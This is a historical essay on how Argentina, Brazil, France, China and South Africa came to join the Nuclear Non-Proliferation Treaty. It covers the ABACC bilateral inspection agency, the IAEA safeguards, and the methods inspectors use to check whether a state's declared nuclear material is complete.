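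Argentina and Brazil also had the same objections to the NPT, and each made it easier for the other to refuse to join. Doyle's *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (1999) reports on a workshop of Argentine, Brazilian and American officials and scholars. It describes an informal understanding that both countries would stay outside the treaty so that other governments could not single out either one. Their foreign ministries had therefore been coordinating nuclear policy long before the two countries agreed to accept any limits.

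A dispute over the Paraná river held back closer cooperation between Argentina and Brazil. In the 1970s Brazil and Paraguay were building Itaipu, a huge hydroelectric dam on the river, and Argentina feared that it would reduce the flow to a dam planned downstream. Brazil's president, General Ernesto Geisel, wrote on a 1974 memorandum about the benefits of nuclear cooperation with Argentina that such cooperation would be possible only "after the resolution of pending issues", including Itaipu. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a study based on Argentine, Brazilian and German archives, quotes his note.

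Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the dispute in October 1979. In May 1980 Geisel's successor, General João Figueiredo, visited Buenos Aires, and the two military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. It covered reactor research, uranium prospecting and fuel manufacture, but not inspections.

The agreement did not end the suspicion between Argentina and Brazil. Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra (2018), in *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina*, describe a secret Brazilian study from the early 1980s warning that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil. In November 1984 the secretary of Brazil's National Security Council signed a document listing nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful use, among the aims of the country's secret programme. Goldemberg was a minister in the Brazilian government that later ended that programme, and his two co-authors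 had worked for the joint inspection agency. The three find no evidence that either country started building a weapon.

The Falklands War of 1982 did more to reduce the mistrust. Brazil was officially neutral but helped Argentina, for example by giving its navy logistical support. According to the 2025 archival study, military planners in both countries then began to worry more about powers from outside the continent than about each other. Britain's victory also discredited Argentina's generals, who gave way to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, in December 1983. A civilian, José Sarney, took over in Brazil in March 1985.

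### Visits without inspections

The idea of mutual inspection predated both countries' civilian governments. In 1977 the American congressman Paul Findley proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and monitor each other's plants without joining the NPT. Brazilian officials dismissed the proposal as one man's initiative. Argentine diplomats liked it, partly because it might ease their dispute with Canada over safeguards.

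Alfonsín's government revived the idea in May 1985 by proposing a system of bilateral control separate from the IAEA. Sarney was not ready to accept inspections, and the Brazilian armed forces limited what he could do. When the two presidents met in the border town of Foz do Iguaçu that November, they instead declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful and set up a joint working group. They put their foreign ministries in charge of it, with the nuclear agencies taking part. Carasales considers this important because the diplomats were the officials most convinced of the need for an agreement, though as a diplomat himself he was likely to think so.

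The visits to sensitive plants began in December 1986, when Brazil let Argentine officials see a São Paulo laboratory where its navy had secretly studied enrichment and reprocessing. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and in April 1988 Sarney received him at the Brazilian navy's plant at Iperó. Brazilian officials saw Argentina's pilot reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November. Each government had also told the other about its success in enriching uranium before announcing it publicly.

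A president touring a plant cannot tell how much uranium it has produced or where that uranium has gone. Carasales notes that until 1989 none of the documents the two countries signed contained the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding". But each president had shown his country's main rival a plant that IAEA inspectors could not enter. After that, either government would have found it hard to keep justifying a secret programme by citing the threat from the other.

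The visits did less to reassure other governments. Some American and West European observers feared that Argentina and Brazil might build a bomb together. In October 1989 an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, brought officials and experts from the two countries to a conference in Montevideo. Several participants in Doyle's workshop thought this conference had helped persuade the Argentines and Brazilians that a purely bilateral system would not end foreign export controls.

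### From declarations to a binding agreement

Two new presidents, Carlos Menem of Argentina (in office from July 1989) and Fernando Collor of Brazil (from March 1990), took the next step. In September 1990 Collor visited an air force base in the Amazon and symbolically closed a shaft that the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test. The same month he told the United Nations that Brazil was giving up even peaceful nuclear explosions.

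Collor and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu on 28 November 1990 and announced that their countries would create a common system to account for all their nuclear material, negotiate an agreement with the IAEA based on that system, and then bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force.

On 18 July 1991, in Guadalajara, Mexico, Argentina and Brazil turned the first part of the plan into a binding agreement. They promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They also renounced peaceful nuclear explosions because they reasoned that nobody could yet technically distinguish an explosive device made for engineering from a weapon.

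The Guadalajara agreement also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which is still the only nuclear inspection agency run by two countries.

### How ABACC works

ABACC administers the Common System of Accounting and Control, a single set of rules under which both countries record their nuclear material. Experts from the two national nuclear commissions spent about a year drafting it. They expected each commission to inspect the other country's plants.

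Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who took part, later explained why the plan changed. If Brazilian officials found uranium missing from an Argentine plant, a technical discrepancy could immediately become a dispute between the two governments. The negotiators therefore decided that an independent agency should make and handle such findings. The presidents' announcement at Foz do Iguaçu that they would create such an agency surprised the experts drafting the rules.

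The agency was also meant to be a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* takes its title from a Brazilian safeguards expert, who compared the agency to cotton packed between two crystals. Brazil worried that international inspectors might take industrial secrets, and it was easier to let them in alongside an agency it partly controlled.

According to *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022), a four-member commission oversees the agency, with one diplomat and one nuclear official from each country. An Argentine and a Brazilian jointly head the secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, and the two governments equally split the agency's budget of about $5 million a year.

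Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Most of the inspectors are engineers and technicians with regular jobs in their own country's nuclear sector. ABACC had 102 inspectors and a permanent staff of 22 in 2015. During a mission, inspectors work only for ABACC and may not take instructions from their governments.

This arrangement gives ABACC inspectors who know the technology well. Goldemberg and colleagues add that these inspectors have a natural interest in preventing a neighbour from getting the bomb. However, inspectors who will soon be checking each other's plants also have a reason to be lenient. Carasales recognised that other countries could not rule out that a two-country agency was superficial or even a cover for collusion. He concluded that the two countries could reassure each other through ABACC, but needed the IAEA to reassure everyone else.

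### A routine inspection

A Brazilian fuel factory records the uranium it receives, processes and ships, and Brazil's nuclear authority declares the totals to ABACC. ABACC plans its inspections a year ahead and coordinates them with the national authorities and the IAEA. To inspect the factory, it calls up Argentine specialists who understand how fuel is made, and IAEA inspectors join them there.

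The inspectors first compare the factory's books with Brazil's declaration. They then check whether the material on site matches the books. They weigh containers and measure their radiation, which indicates what is inside without anyone opening them. They also take small samples, which a laboratory tests for uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. Finally, they check the cameras and seals that protect the material between visits.

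ABACC has no laboratories of its own, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse the Brazilian samples. ABACC adds the results to its database and sends accounting data to the national authorities and the IAEA. If the figures do not match, it tries to lead the effort to resolve the difference, although Goldemberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is often difficult.

In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections, according to Dunlap. Its inspectors made 650 radiation and similar measurements, weighed material 177 times and took 34 samples. They were responsible for 51 sites in Argentina and 26 in Brazil.

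Enrichment plants are harder to inspect than fuel factories because inspectors have to confirm that a plant is not producing undeclared material while its owners keep them from seeing the technology. Working out how to do this took years of experiments with foreign laboratories. Some of the Brazilian plants were also military sites, where nobody had applied safeguards before.

ABACC can check that the two countries' declarations are correct, but it cannot detect undeclared material and activities. Goldemberg and colleagues, who otherwise strongly support the agency, consider this a serious weakness.

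### The agreement with the IAEA

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party safeguards agreement in Vienna on 13 December 1991, less than five months after the Guadalajara agreement. The two governments thus accepted the full-scope safeguards required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty while still refusing to join it.

Argentina and Brazil moved quickly partly because of Iraq, according to Costa's master's thesis *Diplomacia nuclear e inserção internacional* (2025), which uses Brazilian archives. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme had started a discussion about stricter inspections, and the two countries wanted an agreement based on rules they already knew.

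The four-party agreement was almost the same as the one that NPT members sign, but its terms for submarine fuel were stricter. Brazil's navy hoped to build a nuclear-powered submarine, which the NPT allows because a reactor that drives a ship is not an explosive. The standard agreement lets a state take submarine fuel out of safeguards while it is in use, whereas the four-party agreement requires special procedures to show that the fuel is still being used for propulsion.

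ABACC and the IAEA carry out inspections jointly under the agreement. At first IAEA inspectors doubted that ABACC could do serious technical work, and Marzo recalled that convincing them took three years.

Argentina's Congress approved the four-party agreement in August 1992, but Brazil's took until February 1994. The Brazilian Nuclear Energy Association, a professional body, produced a dossier that likened the agreement to joining the NPT. The association's president, with support from the national nuclear commission, lobbied members of Congress to reject the agreement. In 1993 the leader of one of the main parties in the lower house told the government that the navy minister was pressing him to vote against it. Brazil also objected to the provisions on industrial secrets and on information about new plants, then reopened the details with the IAEA and obtained changes.

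Mário César Flores, the head of Brazil's Secretariat for Strategic Affairs, finally won over the officers and legislators by assuring them that only ABACC would carry out inspections, while the IAEA would merely check their quality. The assurance understated the IAEA's role, but it shows how useful ABACC was in Brazilian politics. Even with ABACC, the government needed more than two years to get the agreement through Congress.

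The Treaty of Tlatelolco was easier to join. It took effect for a country only after every state in the region had ratified it and outside powers had accepted its protocols, unless that country waived these conditions. Brazil had ratified the treaty without the waiver, and Argentina had not ratified it at all. Both disliked its special inspections, which they thought were too intrusive and beyond the abilities of the treaty's own small agency. In August 1992 the members unanimously agreed that the IAEA would carry out these inspections instead. The treaty entered into force for Argentina in January 1994 and for Brazil that May.

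By June 1994 Argentina and Brazil had renounced nuclear explosives in two treaties and opened all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection, so joining the NPT would have changed very little about what they could do at home.

### What the suppliers' rule explains

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition for selling reactors, nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons. The United States already applied this condition, but buyers it turned away could often buy from West Germany or Switzerland instead. The new rule removed most of these alternatives.

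Earlier export controls had made both countries' programmes slower and more expensive. For example, American diplomats persuaded some suppliers not to sell key parts for the Ezeiza reprocessing plant, which Argentina never completed. But according to the Stimson Center's summary of a study, the controls also strengthened a nationalist belief that rich countries were victimising Argentina and Brazil. The prospect of foreign investment and advanced technology encouraged people in both countries who wanted a change of policy.

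The 1992 rule cannot explain why Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT, because it required full-scope safeguards, not membership. Both countries met that requirement once the four-party agreement entered into force in March 1994. The rule also cannot have caused them to sign that agreement, because they signed it in 1991. But they probably expected the rule, since several suppliers had adopted the same condition by October 1991. The rule later gave Brazil's government a practical reason to get the agreement through Congress.

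Carasales did not think supply problems were a major cause of the change in policy. Brazil's later conduct supports him as far as the NPT is concerned, because Brazil joined the suppliers' group in 1996 while still outside the treaty. European members had wanted it to join the NPT first, but President Fernando Henrique Cardoso persuaded President Bill Clinton to support its entry without that condition.

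### Whether ABACC replaced the treaty or led to it

In 1985, Alfonsín's government proposed mutual inspection to give other countries sufficient guarantees without joining the NPT, which it considered unnecessary. Collor saw ABACC in much the same way. Costa cites the historian Matias Spektor's finding that Collor never seriously considered signing the NPT. Collor thought cooperation with Argentina made Brazil's criticism of the treaty more respectable.

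Presidents Menem of Argentina and Collor of Brazil founded ABACC for different purposes. Collor wanted an alternative to the NPT, while Menem had already decided to join it. Soon after Menem took office, his government told the new head of Argentina's atomic energy commission that it intended to sign the treaty shortly. Officials from the commission and the foreign ministry persuaded the government to set up a safeguards system with Brazil first, and the United States supported this approach.

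Carasales explained in 1995 that Argentines saw no reason not to join a treaty whose commitments they had already accepted, while Brazilians thought joining was pointless because their existing commitments went further than the treaty's. Both arguments were reasonable. ABACC and the four-party agreement had removed the practical burdens of joining, so each government had to decide how much the symbolic step mattered.

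Menem would probably have brought Argentina into the NPT without ABACC, and perhaps sooner. Brazil's Congress, however, barely tolerated international inspection even when the government presented it as the work of a Brazilian-Argentine agency. Without ABACC, Brazil would probably have accepted full-scope safeguards much later, and joining the NPT in 1998 would have been very difficult.

### Why Argentina joined in 1995

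Menem aligned Argentina closely with the United States after a long tradition of cool relations. He gave up several things that Washington objected to, and some were bigger sacrifices than joining the NPT. Argentina ended its nuclear cooperation with Iran, which Costa says cost the reactor builder INVAP about $25 million. In 1993 it cancelled the Condor II, a ballistic missile that could have carried a nuclear warhead.

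Argentina received some benefits in return. The United States supported its entry into the group of countries that control missile exports. INVAP won a contract to build a research reactor in Egypt after an American competitor withdrew, which Costa interprets as compensation.

Accounts differ on how hard the United States pressed Argentina to join the NPT. According to Costa, Washington warned that staying outside could endanger Argentina's access to advanced industrial goods and foreign finance. Carasales, an Argentine diplomat, said only that difficult steps were easier to take when the government knew that Washington would welcome them. He had reason to present the decision as his country's own, but the two accounts are compatible. A government that had already made friendship with the United States its main foreign policy goal would not have needed much pressure.

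Accession also met little opposition at home. Congress approved it on 23 December 1994 with only token resistance from the Radical Party, to which Alfonsín belonged. The nuclear establishment was too weak to organise stronger resistance. Alfonsín's government had cut its budget, and Menem's planned to break up the atomic energy commission and privatise the power stations.

### Why Brazil waited until 1998

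Supporters of technological independence were stronger in Brazil than in Argentina. In a confidential report in March 1993, Brazil's Secretariat for Strategic Affairs criticised Argentina's decision to give up its missile and join the missile export group. The Secretariat argued that Argentina would come to depend on imported technology, and that Brazil had more to lose because its own research was more advanced. Brazil still joined the group in 1995, under American pressure.

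Cardoso became president in January 1995 and was inclined to join the NPT. His foreign minister, Luiz Felipe Lampreia, persuaded him to wait for the conference on extending the treaty and for the outcome of negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban. British, Australian and American ministers all raised the subject with Lampreia that year. He told a European Union ambassador that Brazil was keeping its position only as a matter of principle.

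The facts largely support Lampreia. Brazil had already accepted the inspections and limits that the treaty would have imposed, so fear of a practical loss can no longer explain its refusal. Domestic politics may also have mattered, since the struggle over the four-party agreement gave Cardoso reason to avoid another nuclear vote until he was confident of winning. Clinton took these difficulties into account when he supported Brazil's entry into the suppliers' group.

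Both of Lampreia's conditions had been met by the end of 1996. Members had made the NPT permanent in May 1995, and the United Nations General Assembly had adopted the test ban in September 1996. At cabinet meetings between March and May 1997, Cardoso's government decided to join the NPT, and it sent the proposal to Congress in June. Congress approved it on 2 July 1998, and Brazil joined that September.

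Costa attributes the decision mainly to the government's concern for its international standing. The government wanted full acceptance in the international community and hoped this would help it win a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. It also thought that joining the treaty would give it more authority to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

Argentina's accession in February 1995 made Brazil's refusal more conspicuous, because the two countries had protected each other from being singled out. According to Costa, Brazil's government concluded that it would soon have no choice but to follow. It still took more than two years to decide and another 16 months to join, whereas China had announced its decision about two months after France did. The loss of its partner seems to have weakened Brazil's position, but not to have determined when Brazil gave it up.

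### How much democracy explains

Relations between Argentina and Brazil were already improving before elected governments took over, although democracy is commonly credited with ending their nuclear rivalry. While both countries were under military rule, they settled the river dispute and signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement, and Brazil helped Argentina in the Falklands War.

The generals who signed the 1980 cooperation agreement were also running secret enrichment programmes, which they never let each other inspect. Visits to those plants began only under civilian presidents. Brazil's 1988 constitution then restricted all nuclear activity to peaceful purposes and required congressional approval for it. Civilian control over the armed forces was probably necessary for inspections, since the Brazilian military was still strong enough under Sarney to delay them.

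Democracy is a much weaker explanation for why the two countries joined the NPT. Argentina stayed outside the treaty for 11 years after its return to civilian rule, and Brazil for 13. Alfonsín, the president most closely associated with Argentine democracy, proposed inspections as a way to avoid joining. Brazil's elected legislators delayed the four-party agreement for two years.

Economic policy changed closer to the time of accession. Menem and Collor both cut state spending, privatised companies and tried to attract foreign investors. Participants in Doyle's workshop thought these policies strengthened groups in both countries that saw unsafeguarded nuclear work as an obstacle to trade. That explanation fits Menem's decision to join the NPT well. But Collor still rejected the treaty, so a government could open its economy and its nuclear plants to foreigners without seeing any need to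 join.

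## What joining required of each state and what each then did

An accession is shallow when membership requires little that the state is not already doing, and demanding when the state has to stop, destroy or reveal something it would rather keep. Other governments can obtain a shallow accession more easily, but it changes less and gives them little evidence of how the new member will behave when the treaty conflicts with its interests.

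The accession date is a poor guide to what joining required, because several of the five states made their main concessions earlier. South Africa had no complete bombs left when it joined on 10 July 1991, but it had dismantled them in order to join, so giving them up was part of what joining required. Argentina and Brazil accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material in 1994. Brazil's President Collor had wanted this as an alternative to the treaty, so it was hardly a concession made in order to join. Argentina is an intermediate case, because President Menem already intended to join when he agreed to the inspections.

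| State | What membership added | Kind of accession |
|---|---|---|
| France | A legal duty in place of a voluntary promise | Shallow |
| Brazil | A second legal ban on nuclear explosives it had already renounced | Shallow |
| Argentina | The same as for Brazil | Shallow, after earlier costs borne partly in order to join |
| China | A legal duty to require inspection of its nuclear exports | Shallow at home, potentially costly abroad |
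| South Africa | No bombs, and inspection of all its nuclear material | Costly |

### France's last nuclear tests

The treaty does not stop nuclear-weapon states from testing, so joining left France free to continue its most controversial nuclear activity. In April 1992, while parliament was considering accession, Mitterrand suspended the tests. The Soviet Union had declared a moratorium the previous October, and the United States and Britain also stopped in 1992. According to a history of the test-ban talks by the French atomic energy commission (CEA), governments had begun to think a ban would help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and could lead to disarmament, because states use tests to improve their weapons.

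Mitterrand kept the moratorium until he left office in May 1995. That month the treaty's members extended the treaty indefinitely and called on the nuclear-weapon states to exercise "utmost restraint" over testing until they had agreed a complete ban. On 13 June the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would carry out a final series of tests. He argued that France needed the data to keep its weapons reliable and to replace live tests with computer simulation.

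France exploded six nuclear devices in French Polynesia between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996, two fewer than the maximum it had announced. Australia, New Zealand and Japan protested strongly, and there were riots in Tahiti. Chirac declared the tests over on 29 January. France signed the test ban treaty in September 1996, ratified it in April 1998 and dismantled its Pacific test site.

The tests broke no rule of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they came within months of a conference at which non-nuclear states had agreed to give up nuclear weapons permanently. Membership evidently did not restrain France when its weapons designers wanted to test. It is harder to say why France stopped testing for good. The protests may have shortened the series, but Chirac had said from the start that it would be the last, and states were already negotiating a complete test ban.

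### China's sales to Algeria and Pakistan

Membership was more likely to change China's nuclear exports than any other part of its conduct. The Congressional Research Service's September 1996 report to the US Congress, *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, describes several sales from before and after China joined.

Before it joined the NPT, China secretly agreed in 1983 to supply Algeria with a nuclear reactor. When an American newspaper disclosed the project in April 1991, the Chinese Foreign Ministry denied the story. Less than three weeks later it acknowledged the reactor and put its power at 10 to 15 megawatts. Some American intelligence analysts thought the cooling towers could support as much as 60 megawatts, which would make the reactor a better source of bomb material. China argued that it had not needed to ask for inspection because it did not join the IAEA until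 1984. Algeria promised to accept inspection anyway, and joined the NPT in January 1995. If China had been a member of the treaty, it could not legally have supplied such a reactor without safeguards.

Pakistan was a more serious problem. American intelligence believed that China had given it a bomb design in the 1980s, and in 1993 the CIA's director testified that China had probably provided weapons-related help before joining the treaty. On 31 December 1991, two days after Chinese legislators approved accession, China contracted to build Pakistan a $500 million power reactor at Chashma, after France and Germany had declined to sell it one. Pakistan asked the IAEA to inspect the Chashma reactor but kept the rest of its programme closed. This satisfied the treaty's rule on exports but fell short of the full-scope safeguards that France by then required.

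The ring magnet sale involved much less money. Between December 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese state company reportedly delivered 5,000 magnets, worth about $70,000, to the laboratory at Kahuta that enriched uranium for Pakistan's weapons programme. Analysts believed the magnets were for the bearings that hold the top of a spinning centrifuge in place. No inspectors had access to Kahuta, so the Congressional Research Service describes the sale as an apparent violation of the treaty.

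The Washington Times revealed the sale in February 1996. A Chinese vice foreign minister did not deny it, but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". The United States suspended new export financing for China for a month while officials argued about sanctions. Boeing and Westinghouse warned the White House that sanctions would hurt their business in China, and the Clinton administration also wanted Beijing's help with talks on Korea. On 10 May the administration announced it would impose no sanctions. It said Chinese leaders had denied knowing about the magnets, and that it had no evidence that China's government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's weapons programme. The CIA's director reportedly thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale.

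China announced its side of the settlement the next day, when a spokesman said that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities". China had joined the treaty four years earlier, and the pledge partly repeated a promise it had already made. The pledge went further than the treaty because it covered any kind of assistance, while the treaty covers nuclear material and specialised equipment. But it did not mention magnets, and it still allowed China to sell to a country that kept other plants closed to inspectors. American officials had asked for broader public commitments, but China refused.

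Over the next two years China introduced the export controls it had lacked when it joined. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros, 2001) lists 1997 nuclear export laws that matched international standards, entry into the Zangger Committee the same year, and a 1998 law on dual-use nuclear goods. China also promised to end new nuclear cooperation with Iran, which the treaty did not require, since Iran was a member. In return the United States put the 1985 nuclear trade agreement into effect. Early in 1998 Washington quietly raised with China a planned sale of nuclear-related chemicals to Iran, which China investigated and cancelled.

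On this evidence, accession changed Chinese exports slowly, and only with further American pressure and rewards. It helped by giving other governments a legal commitment to cite when they complained. China's nuclear trade with Pakistan continued. NTI's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011) records that in September 2010 the two countries confirmed plans for a third and fourth reactor at Chashma. China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and the group's rules prohibit new reactor sales to a country like Pakistan. Beijing maintained that the deal, contracted in 2003, was consistent with its obligations and under IAEA safeguards.

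China also kept testing its own weapons after it joined. It exploded a device on 15 May 1995, three days after the conference that had called for restraint ended, and last tested on 29 July 1996. It began a moratorium the next day and signed the test ban that September.

### South Africa's undeclared past

South Africa joined without disclosing that it had once had nuclear weapons. A state that joins late must start negotiating a safeguards agreement by the day it accedes. It then has eighteen months from the start of those talks to bring the agreement into force. South Africa's took effect in less than ten weeks, on 16 September 1991. On 30 October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and the plants that held it, and the first inspectors arrived in November.

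Stumpf maintained that South Africa had no duty to disclose the weapons programme. He argued that the treaty applies only from the date of accession, and that inspectors were entitled to know about nuclear material and facilities but not about projects that had already ended. This is a fair reading of the text, but it meant that inspectors had to examine a large stock of weapons-grade uranium without being told why South Africa had made it.

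The dismantling was also less complete at accession than the government later implied. Technicians returned the last of the bomb uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) on the night of 5 September 1991, eight weeks after South Africa joined but before the safeguards agreement took effect. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website that draws on the work of the physicist David Albright, Armscor cleaned the building where it had made the bombs so that it could plausibly deny the work. Workers removed walls and broke up the concrete floor until radiation fell to its natural level. Drawings, photographs and non-nuclear bomb parts still existed, and Armscor began destroying many of them only in 1992.

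### How inspectors test for completeness

Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by weighing and sampling the material it lists. These checks cannot directly show that the declaration is complete, because a hidden stock would be elsewhere.

In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency's director general to report on whether South Africa's declaration was complete. The main difficulty was a pilot enrichment plant, which had produced highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1990 without inspection. To estimate how much it should have made, inspectors had to reconstruct its history from the uranium that went in and everything that came out.

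An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235, and splits it into an enriched product and a much larger quantity of waste. The uranium-235 going in must equal the total in the product, the waste and any losses. Inspectors who know the other quantities can therefore calculate how much product the plant made and compare it with the state's declaration, though errors in the waste figures will throw off the calculation.

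Stumpf explains that the waste was the weak point in accounting for the plant's uranium. It filled more than 270 cylinders, which together contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product. Because waste has little commercial value, the operators had not mixed each cylinder's contents evenly or measured them accurately enough for later inspection. The plant had also lost a large quantity of gas in an August 1979 accident, and at various times it had made reactor fuel as well as bomb material.

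### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are illustrative and are not South Africa's own. Suppose that a plant makes uranium enriched to 90% and that its waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. For each kilogram of product, the natural uranium it needs is

(90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 218 kg.

One kilogram leaves as product and about 217 kg as waste. If the records give the waste as 0.30% uranium-235 when it is really 0.28%, the difference over 217 kg is about 0.043 kg of uranium-235. That amount could have left the plant as undeclared product, and the records would still balance.

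Over 500 kg of product, the same error would hide about 22 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. A small, consistent error in measuring waste could therefore hide almost enough for one bomb. South Africa's simple design needed more, about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium per bomb, based on the Nuclear Weapon Archive's estimate of 390 kg for seven bombs.

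The total error depends on whether the individual errors all go the same way. If the waste filled 270 equal cylinders and the errors were independent, most would cancel out, and the total error would typically be little more than 1 kg. A badly calibrated instrument or a poor sampling method would affect every cylinder alike, and taking more samples in the same way would not help. Inspectors therefore needed a second source of evidence, so they compared the plant's operating records with the declared output over 21 months.

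### De Klerk's announcement and the verdict

In September 1992, six months before South Africa admitted to having built bombs, the IAEA reported that it had found nothing to suggest that the country's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. The report was not necessarily wrong, because South Africa had declared the uranium from the bombs and concealed only its earlier use in weapons. Inspectors can therefore account for a state's material without uncovering a weapons programme.

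The finding did not end the suspicion. Inspectors had found about 400 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and hints of what they had seen reached the press, although the IAEA keeps inspection results confidential. Iraq had recently shown that a treaty member could run a secret programme, and some governments alleged that South Africa had not declared all its enriched uranium. The ANC was also pressing for full disclosure before the first elections open to all races.

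On 24 March 1993 De Klerk told a joint session of parliament that South Africa had built six of a planned seven nuclear devices. He complained that allegations against South Africa were becoming a campaign that harmed its commercial nuclear exports. He said that the country had never carried out a secret nuclear test, and had neither received weapons technology from another country nor supplied any. He offered the IAEA full access to the former weapons facilities and their records, though he insisted that the treaty did not require it.

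The offer greatly widened what inspectors could check. They examined how South Africa had destroyed the bomb parts and what it was then using the equipment for, and they supervised the destruction of the two test shafts in the Kalahari. According to Stumpf, the IAEA's General Conference accepted in September 1993 that the material inventory was complete and the weapons programme dismantled. The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the agency's finding on the weapons facilities to late 1994. Armscor was still destroying minor components that year, so the inspectors may have had more to verify after the 1993 decision.

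Some of de Klerk's claims remain hard to check because South Africa had shredded most of the classified papers by the time he spoke. The Nuclear Weapon Archive notes that much of the information about the country's collaboration with Israel appears to be lost. Destroying the designs made it harder for a later government to rebuild the bombs, but it also removed evidence of how South Africa had built them.

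The investigation depended heavily on South Africa's willingness to help. The government had accepted a policy of openness even before it joined, which Stumpf summarised as an invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". The IAEA could have demanded special inspections instead, but he thought Iraq and North Korea had shown how quickly these become confrontational. He also complained that foreign governments had applied unnecessary pressure during the investigation, which might have derailed it in other circumstances. He was bound to resent the pressure as head of the organisation under investigation, however, and de Klerk gave suspicion abroad as one of his reasons for finally disclosing the programme.

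South Africa later went beyond what the treaty required. An August 1993 law made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. South Africa also joined both main groups of nuclear suppliers. In June 1995, negotiators finished the text of an African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty at Pelindaba, the AEC's headquarters.

### Argentina, Brazil and the limits of inspection

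After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA wanted stronger legal powers to look for undeclared activities. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that signs must report on its nuclear research, imports and uranium production, and let inspectors visit places beyond its declared plants. The Protocol is mainly a tool for checking that a state has declared everything. Argentina and Brazil have long resisted it.

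Brazil's best-known dispute with the IAEA was over a declared enrichment plant at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state. In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open the plant and put panels around the centrifuges so that inspectors could not see them. The government said it was protecting a Brazilian design from industrial espionage. The IAEA wanted a clear view because hidden pipework could let an operator divert uranium or enrich it further than declared. Under a compromise late that year, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections but kept the centrifuges covered. Brazil had made the same argument about industrial secrets in the 1990s, so joining the treaty had not changed its attitude to inspection.

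Brazil's reason for rejecting the Protocol is more political. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out any additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. Brazil has also been wary of the IAEA using broader evidence. Kassenova describes a 2012 dispute over the agency's plan to assess each state as a whole, using all available information, instead of concentrating on individual plants as before. Brazil asked how the agency would use information from third parties, and objected that a factor such as a state's "level of cooperation" was subjective. Brazil's main concerns eased after the IAEA promised that the approach would create no new obligations and would not replace the Protocol.

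Export rules gave Argentina and Brazil a reason to sign an Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group told its members to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states that had one. Argentina and Brazil, both members of the group, insisted on an exception for regional systems such as ABACC. Brazil's foreign ministry then presented ABACC as an alternative to the Protocol. But Kassenova points out that the exception applies "pending" a Protocol, which other specialists read as meaning that both countries should eventually sign. The exception nevertheless removed much of the commercial pressure to do so.

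Argentina came closer to changing its position. After Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015, some of his key advisers argued that signing the Protocol would benefit the country. Kassenova thought Argentina had more to gain than Brazil, because its nuclear industry depends more on exports and the Protocol would give customers more confidence. In March 2016, a group of Argentine academics and foreign policy specialists objected that signing without Brazil would end the safeguards system the two countries had created 25 years earlier. Argentina preferred to decide jointly with Brazil, so Brazil's refusal made signing harder.

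The commercial argument has probably become stronger since then. *Argentina y Estados Unidos ratificaron su cooperación bilateral* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Argentine and American officials met in Washington in February 2026 to speed up talks on a nuclear cooperation agreement to replace one that expires in 2027. They discussed export controls and the verification of safeguards, but the report does not mention the Protocol. *Argentina Takes Its Nuclear Export Plan to Vienna* (Caldero, 2026) reports that in September Argentina presented the IAEA's General Conference with a plan to sell nuclear technology abroad. As of October 2026, Argentina and Brazil both still appear to be outside the Protocol.

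Brazil's nuclear-powered submarine could become a harder test. The treaty allows naval reactors, but inspectors cannot easily check fuel inside a submarine at sea, and Kassenova noted in 2016 that no non-nuclear-weapon state had yet put such a programme under safeguards. Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), an interview with the admiral in charge, reported that Brazil was still negotiating the inspection arrangements with the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Argentine director general, had called in 2024 for strict inspection, which Brazil feared would reveal sensitive details of the design.

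Technicians are assembling a land-based prototype of the reactor at Iperó, where Sarney received Alfonsín in 1988. Primicias' *Lula defenderá soberanía en visita a centro nuclear brasileño* reported in August 2026 that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva planned to visit the site three days after launching his re-election campaign, in which national sovereignty was a main theme. Conceding anything to foreign inspectors would have been awkward then.

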